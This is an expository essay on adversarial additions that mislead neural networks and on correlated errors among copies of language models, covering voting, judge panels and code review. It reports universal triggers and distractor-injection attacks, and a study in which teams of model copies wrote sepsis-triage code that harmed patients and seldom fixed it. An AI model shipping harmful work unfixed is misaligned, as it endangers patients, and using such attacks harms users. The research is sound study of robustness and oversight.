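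Large networks can behave like linear models, though they aren't linear, if the same few directions matter for many inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues checked this by finding, for each of many photographs, the smallest change that altered the network's label. These changes pointed in far fewer directions than random changes would. When all changes were the same size, a random change fooled one network on about 10 percent of photographs, a random change restricted to the 100 most widely shared directions fooled it on 38 percent, and the universal pattern fooled it on 85 percent.

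Added text can work in much the same way. In the attention formula from the prefix theorem, an added token contributes its own vector v_0 to the output for every question, so it pulls all the outputs towards the same point, though by different amounts. Jev's results fit this account, since *FlipJev* searched for text that would turn a correct "yes" into "no", and text that favours "no" regardless of the question would carry over to other tasks.

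*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traces such directions in the weights to the training data. A classifier learns whatever helps it predict the label, including highly predictive patterns that a small change to the input can reverse.

Suppose a word occurs in 16 percent of the contradictory sentence pairs in a training set and in 2 percent of the others. A model that has learned this correctly should add

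ln(0.16 / 0.02) = ln 8 ≈ 2.1

to the log-odds of "contradiction" whenever the word appears. If someone adds the word to a pair where the right answer led by 1.5, that answer is now behind by 0.6. Where it led by 4, it still leads by 1.9. The word was real evidence in the training data, but it stops being evidence once someone inserts it everywhere, and the weights still count it. Wallace and colleagues found that their most effective words matched known biases of this kind in the training set.

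To test the theory on images, Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures slightly so that a network mistook them for another class, then labelled them as that class. A person looking at the training set would see, for example, dogs labelled as cats. A new network trained on these pictures could still classify unaltered photographs correctly, so the slight alterations must have carried real information about the classes.

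Later work disputes what these features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that truly useful features should also support other kinds of learning. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many brittle features respond to small parts of meaningful ones, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than to meaningless quirks of the dataset. Both explanations still give the data a large role.

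### What carries over to another model

If a weakness were an accident of one set of weights, an addition found on one model should do little to another. The six image networks had different designs and weights but learned from the same collection of photographs. The table shows how often each network's pattern changed a label:

| Pattern computed for | On that network | On the other five |
|---|---|---|
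| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |

Every pattern worked on every network, which suggests that the networks had all learned something in common from the photographs. But the data can't be the whole explanation, because each pattern worked best on its own network, and the highest figures in the right-hand column come from pairs with similar designs, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19.

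The language results are similar. Wallace and colleagues chose their single words using two models and then tested them on a third, whose accuracy on sentence pairs where one follows from the other also fell to about 1 percent or less. All three models were trained on the same dataset. Transfer from DeepSeek V3 to R1 is weaker evidence about the role of data, because DeepSeek built both from the same base model. The Qwen model is more interesting because it started from different weights and was trained on R1's outputs.

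Random text doesn't transfer like this. When Zhang and colleagues compared which questions the made-up words had affected, the average correlation between models was zero. Within GPT-5.4, though, different kinds of irrelevant text tended to affect some of the same questions, with a correlation of 0.37 on the test of academic knowledge. Answers to questions that people might find ambiguous were no more likely to change. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial inputs that exploit features of the data, which other models are likely to have learned too, from those that exploit blind spots in one set of weights. An addition that works on several models is probably of the first kind, and the effects of random text look more like the second.

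### Instructions, filters and retraining

The simplest fix is to tell the model to ignore irrelevant text or to reason more carefully. *Implicit Reasoning Steering via Concept Chaining* (2026) cites a method that improves robustness by having the model explicitly check which references it relies on. But a model can only follow such an instruction if it can tell which text is irrelevant, and the economics passages caused errors because they looked relevant. Models rated the problems containing them as slightly easier, though that difference could be chance. Asking for a full explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points with or without the passage, so the gap between the two versions stayed the same.

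Reasoning helps models more with meaningless text than with distracting facts. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to reason step by step, the average loss on its worst-affected tenth of questions fell from 19.7 to 6.4 points. GPT-5.4 also became much more stable with a little reasoning, but raising the effort from medium to high did not reduce its worst losses further. When mathematics problems contained distracting facts, the reasoning models in *DAGGER* (2026) still lost 14 to 20 points while writing about five times as many tokens as ordinary models.

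A filter can remove the added text before the model reads it, much as GlitchPatch replaces bad tokens. *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) did this for images with a separately trained network, without changing the classifier's weights. For language models, strings of odd words should be easy to catch because they are unlike ordinary writing. A fluent sentence about saving money isn't odd, so the filter has to judge whether it is relevant to the question. Strict filters also discard useful text, as the similarity cut-off in PersistBench discarded helpful notes.

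The remaining option is to train the model on examples that contain misleading additions. Yang, Huang and colleagues found in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* that training with strong distractors helped on school mathematics problems, including kinds that the training hadn't covered. In *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) inserted unrelated tasks into prompts, with instructions to do them. R1's score on a knowledge test fell from 89.2 percent to less than 1 percent, and training on such examples raised other models' scores by more than 50 points in difficult cases. Plain inserted instructions lowered R1's score on that test just as much, so R1 probably failed because it followed the added text, not because the added task was hard. It may be easier to train a model to ignore inserted instructions than to ignore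 plausible facts.

A model that resists a fixed set of additions may still fail on others. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained a network on photographs that included ten universal patterns, then computed a new pattern for the retrained network. The new pattern changed the label of 76.2 percent of photographs, down from 93.7 percent before retraining. After a second round with fresh patterns, the rate rose to 80 percent, and further rounds brought no improvement. *Seirênes* (2026) uses distractions that change during training, so the model can't simply learn to ignore a fixed list.

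## What identical copies of a model get wrong together

Text that misleads one copy of a model will probably mislead the others, because they share the same weights. For the same reason, a vote among copies is unlikely to remove a failure that persists across all prompts, even if each copy has its own role, documents and notes from earlier work. Developers still often have copies vote or review one another's work to catch errors. How well this works depends on how the errors are spread across questions.

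### The limit on voting

Suppose each copy gets its own context, drawn independently from a large set, and the copies then vote. Let e(q) be the chance that a copy with a random context gets question q wrong, and assume each question has one tempting wrong answer that receives all the wrong votes. With an odd number of copies N, the majority is wrong with probability

Σ_{k > N/2} C(N, k) e(q)^k (1 − e(q))^(N − k)

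where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of N. As N grows, the share of wrong votes settles at e(q). The majority is then almost always right if e(q) is below one half and almost always wrong if it is above. The number of errors therefore approaches the number of questions that most contexts get wrong, and adding still more copies won't remove those errors.

Take 100 questions, of which a copy misses 80 only 5 percent of the time, 12 of them 40 percent of the time, and 8 every time. The expected numbers of errors are:

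| Questions | Chance that one copy is wrong | One copy | Majority of eleven | Unlimited copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 5% | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| 12 | 40% | 4.8 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 8 | 100% | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8 |
| All 100 | | 16.8 | 11.0 | 8 |

Voting is worth doing here because it removes more than half of the errors. But the first eleven copies remove about six errors, and all later copies together remove only three more.

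Voting can also increase errors. If copies miss the 12 middle questions 60 percent of the time instead of 40, one copy errs on 19.2 questions on average, a majority vote of eleven copies on about 17, and a majority vote of an unlimited number on 20. A vote of many copies can get a question wrong even if 40 percent of contexts reliably produce the right answer, so not every question it gets wrong is a context-invariant failure.

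### Two votes from any number of copies

A formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent votes that N correlated votes are worth:

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1) r)

Here r is the correlation between two copies' errors across questions. It is 0 if knowing where one copy fails doesn't help predict where the other fails, and 1 if both always fail on the same questions. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging N independent votes divides the variance by N, but averaging correlated votes divides it only by N / (1 + (N − 1) r). With r = 0.5, three copies count as 1.5 independent votes, eleven as 1.83 and a hundred as 1.98. Adding more copies never raises the total above 1/r, which is 2 in this case.

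In the example, r is about 0.52. The copies answer each question independently, but some questions are harder for all of them. The average of e(q) is 0.168 and the average of its square is 0.1012, so

r = (0.1012 − 0.168²) / (0.168 × 0.832) ≈ 0.52

The effective number of votes doesn't determine how many errors an unlimited majority makes, though. Compare the 100 questions above, called set A, with a set B in which copies miss 28 questions 60 percent of the time and never miss the other 72:

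| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by one copy | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| Correlation r | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Errors by an unlimited majority | 8 | 28 |
| Questions that every copy misses | 8 | 0 |

Set B is the best case for the access view, because at least one copy answers each question correctly. Yet the majority answer is much less accurate than a single copy's, so a correct answer among the copies helps only if someone can recognise it.

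Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured how redundant repeated answers are. They had 28 models approve or reject items in four tasks, such as checking whether a program was correct. They estimated the latent correlation, or the correlation between hidden scores assumed to lie behind the yes-or-no votes. For repeated samples from one model, the median correlation was 1.00. Taking the majority vote of three such samples reduced the average loss by only 0.001.

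For models from different families, the latent correlation was about 0.6. Under Li and Hai's simplest model, an unlimited majority of voters who are each right with probability p still errs with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where ρ is the latent correlation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each voter is right 80 percent of the time, a correlation of 0.6 leaves an error rate of 14 percent, compared with 20 percent for a single voter. As the correlation approaches 1, voting gains nothing. The figure of 1.00 comes from repeating the same prompt, however, so copies with different contexts could do better.

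### When wrong answers coincide

Real questions often have several plausible wrong answers, which helps voting. If 40 percent of copies are right, the right answer wins easily when the other 60 percent split evenly among six wrong answers, but loses when they all choose the same one.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measures this with a collision index, the probability that two wrong answers drawn independently for the same question are the same. For a question with n wrong answers, of which n_a give the particular answer a,

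C = Σ_a n_a (n_a − 1) / (n (n − 1))

If a model answers a question eight times and is wrong six times, giving 12 four times and 15 twice, the index is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5), or about 0.47.

The experiment used two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, which can run with thinking on or off using the same weights. Each answered every problem eight times at a temperature of 0.6. The table shows the average index in each mode, with thinking off first:

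| Test | 8 billion weights | 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 → 0.509 | 0.297 → 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 → 0.263 | 0.096 → 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 → 0.253 | 0.163 → 0.594 |
| GPQA-Diamond (four options) | 0.650 → 0.771 | 0.609 → 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.601 → 0.748 | 0.590 → 0.771 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.133. Thinking also made the models more accurate, so the two modes made errors on different sets of problems. When Althoubi counted only problems on which both modes made at least two errors, the index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough data. The ten comparisons come from only two models in one family, so they are less conclusive than ten independent results.

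A rise of this size can change the result of a vote. Suppose 45 percent of copies answer a question correctly and the rest split between two wrong answers. At an index of 0.65, the more popular wrong answer gets about 43 percent of the votes and the correct answer wins. At 0.77, that wrong answer gets about 48 percent and wins.

Thinking also leaves fewer problems on which most answers are wrong. Across the ten comparisons, the average share of such problems fell from 36.9 to 13.6 percent. On MATH-500, this roughly offset the greater difficulty of outvoting the remaining errors. Across all eight models in the study, voting over eight answers removed about a quarter of a single answer's errors on that test, whether or not the models were thinking. On the other four tests, voting removed 16 percent of the thinking models' errors and 9 percent of the others'. Thinking therefore did not make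 voting less useful overall.

Weighting votes by confidence didn't help pick the right answer. Althoubi tried 280 combinations of method, test and model, and none reliably beat a plain majority vote. One common measure of confidence is how probable the model finds its answer. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, more probable answers were more likely to be right with thinking off, but more likely to be wrong with thinking on.

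### Different weights, similar text

Different models often make the same mistakes, so using several helps less than it would if each had its own blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on another set of questions, the figure was 42 percent, against 13 percent by chance.

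Models from the same company or with the same basic design tended to make more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. Faulty answer keys may contribute to this similarity, but almost every pair of models agreed more than chance would predict, including weaker models, which faulty keys should affect less.

These figures are compatible with the 9.6 percent overlap that Tan and colleagues found between two models' self-consistent errors, because Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong. A second model can correct many of the first one's errors and still tend to give the same wrong answer on the rest.

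Several newer studies have measured how correlated errors affect a panel of models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related, for instance whether one contradicted the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so by the formula the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent voters. Their combined vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. Independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94 percent. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 percent of that gap, even with access to the right answers.

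The right answer in that test was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the models' errors may have been reasonable disagreements. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar result on legal questions. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, the best single model on 90.5 percent, and at least one model on 98.4 percent. The panel therefore resembles set B, because some models give right answers that voting doesn't select.

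*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) focuses on β, the share of questions that every model gets wrong. A system that chooses among the models' answers can be right on at most 1 − β of the questions. All 67 models tested were wrong on 17 of 330 problems from MATH-500, or 5.2 percent. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3 percent. Chen also proves that pairwise correlations can't determine β, and sets A and B illustrate this for identical copies.

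The 5.2 percent figure is probably too high. It implies that no model could score above 94.8 percent on those problems, but Althoubi's four thinking models, none with more than 32 billion weights, averaged between 94.8 and 96.4 percent on the full test with one answer per problem. Some of the 17 failures may therefore be faults in the grading or the answer key. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) checked such cases by hand. Four models from different families gave the same rejected answer on 6 of 198 science questions. Two of these answers were right but in the wrong format, and a third gave the right energy per mole, but the key had it per gram. On 530 mathematics problems, the four models never agreed on a wrong answer.

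Models with different weights can share blind spots when their training data has the same gaps. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study this for yes-or-no classifiers. They distinguish errors caused by random choices in training, which can differ between runs, from errors caused by gaps in the training data. If a kind of case makes up one in 1,000 examples, a training set of 3,000 examples contains none of them about 5 percent of the time (0.999^3000). Every model trained on that set lacks the evidence it needs, so training more models on it doesn't help. Doubling the data lowers the chance of such a gap to about 0.25 percent.

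Companies draw much of their language models' training text from the same websites. If the web states a fact in only one direction, the reversal curse should affect every model that learned the fact there by next-token training. Shared data would also help explain why, in earlier experiments, misleading additions that caused errors in one model often caused errors in others. Switching to a model with different weights therefore helps more with errors specific to one training run than with errors caused by gaps in the shared training text.

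### How much roles change the errors

Giving copies different roles is cheaper than using different models, but it usually makes their errors less independent than a change of model would. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, compared the two using three small open models on seven sets of questions. The table shows the best average accuracy that voting reached with up to 16 voters:

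| Voters | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Copies of one model with the same prompt | 65.5% |
| Copies of one model with different personas | 66.0% |
| Different models with the same prompt | 71.5% |
| Different models with different personas | 76.9% |

Personas added half a point to copies of a single model and more than five points to a mixture of models. It is unclear why the mixture gained more. *SynthAVE* (2026) also found that adding a new prompt helped less than adding a new model family. In a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt, errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families, and the whole panel was worth about 2.6 independent votes.

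Giving copies of a model different roles works better when the roles make them reason differently. In *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026), errors had a correlation of 0.388 among more distinct personas and 0.461 among more similar ones. At those correlations, the votes of any number of personas are worth at most 2.6 independent votes for the distinct set and 2.2 for the similar set. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) had models check proofs using twelve prompts, each aimed at a different aspect of correctness. Combining the twelve verdicts worked better than repeating the best single prompt twelve times. Merging all the instructions into one prompt was no better than the basic prompt.

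In teams that divide up work, roles can matter much more. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked a single copy of a Claude model to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They also gave the task to a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep costs to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both.

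Programs written by teams of Claude Mythos Preview copies had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than programs written by a single copy. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two other models. Coders in a team mostly kept to their own part of the program. Teams were less likely to test the finished program, and when they found that it would harm patients, they were less likely to try to fix it. In a statistical analysis, these differences accounted for 84 percent of the gap, though that estimate relies on another Claude model's reading of the transcripts.

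The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. Teams with both changes caught about as many sepsis cases as a single copy. Having copies review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. The combined remedy also worked best on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, although it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6.

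This is good evidence for the access view, because the model wrote safer programs when working alone, and changing the roles largely restored that behaviour without changing the weights. But the roles brought back something the model could already do. A safety lead with the same blind spot as the coders would still miss the problem.

### When copies read each other's mistakes

Votes are even less independent when copies see one another's answers. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put a wrong answer into the context, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier reply. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then performed 38 percent worse on spatial problems and 40 percent worse on coding. In tests on smaller models, repeating the mistake five times instead of once lowered performance by at least another 14 percent.

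The test used coding problems that the model had already failed once, and the inserted mistake was usually the model's most common error. Both choices make the test harder than an ordinary conversation. They also make it a fair imitation of a team of copies, since the other copies will tend to make the same error.

Correct answers in the context can also make outputs more alike. When Nam and colleagues showed a model one working solution to a programming problem, the model tended to repeat that approach and produced fewer different solutions. This does no harm if the solution is good, but it leaves fewer alternatives for voting or later checking.

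If the copies in set A answer one after another and each repeats the first answer, the group makes 16.8 errors regardless of its size, because it has only one independent vote. Copies should therefore answer before they see what the others wrote. The same applies to shared memory, where one copy's wrong conclusion can enter every other copy's context. Training on examples that contained mistakes improved models' results in bad contexts by 43 to 60 percent compared with ordinary training, but this requires changing the weights.

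### Checks from outside the weights

A copy of a model is a poor check on errors that all copies make. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) used one model for every role in a fact-checking procedure. Some copies proposed quotations for or against a claim, and another copy judged each quotation without seeing what it was supposed to prove. In an early test, the procedure reached a verdict on 50 claims and was wrong on 22. A single copy working alone had also been wrong on the same 22.

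In the main test of 300 claims, replacing the auditor with a model from another company didn't make the verdicts more accurate or their errors more independent of the single judge's. One possible reason is that every model read the same passages. Showing one small model the passages in five different orders and taking a vote raised its correct verdicts from 186 to 196.

Reviewing code is also hard for other models. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models each reviewed 1,090 wrong programs and 1,090 correct ones. The lenient reviewers, including four Claude models, accepted 77 to 95 percent of the wrong programs. The strict reviewers, including GPT-6 Astra, rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct programs. Given a correct and a wrong program for the same request, the reviewers told them apart in only 4 to 19 percent of cases.

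Running a program gives evidence that doesn't depend on how a model reads the code. Yet in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), review agents ran code in only about 8 percent of their steps. In one task, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment in the code and the description of the change both stated the intended behaviour. Testing the condition could have exposed the fault.

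A test is a weaker check on a program if the same model wrote both. *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out that a model may overlook a case when it writes the program and overlook it again when it writes the test. The paper cites a study in which one copy of a model handed work to another. Of the tasks on which at least one copy failed, both failed on 90 percent, and using a different model reduced the overlap. Some of those joint failures must have come from the second copy inheriting the first one's mistakes, so the 90 percent figure does not directly measure shared blind spots.

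Tools and experiments help most when they don't rely on the model's judgement for the answer. A counting program that reads the original text can correct a miscount that every copy makes, and a laboratory measurement can correct an error in the training text, but someone still has to know that the answer needs checking.

People are useful partly because their errors vary more than models' errors do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The typical range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula, the three models are worth about 1.2 effective votes, while three people would be worth 1.9 to 2.5. Kohli's measure gave 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for human annotators and 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models on the same tasks.

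People should check a random sample of the answers on which every copy agrees, as well as the questions on which copies disagree. Checking only the disputed questions would save time, but in set A it would miss the worst errors. Eleven copies answer about 54 of the 100 questions unanimously, and all 8 context-invariant failures are among them, so 15 percent of the unanimous answers are wrong. The majority is wrong on only about 6 percent of the disputed questions. Real panels are less extreme. When Kohli's nine models all agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with 72.0 percent overall, but independent voters would have been right on nearly all of those questions.
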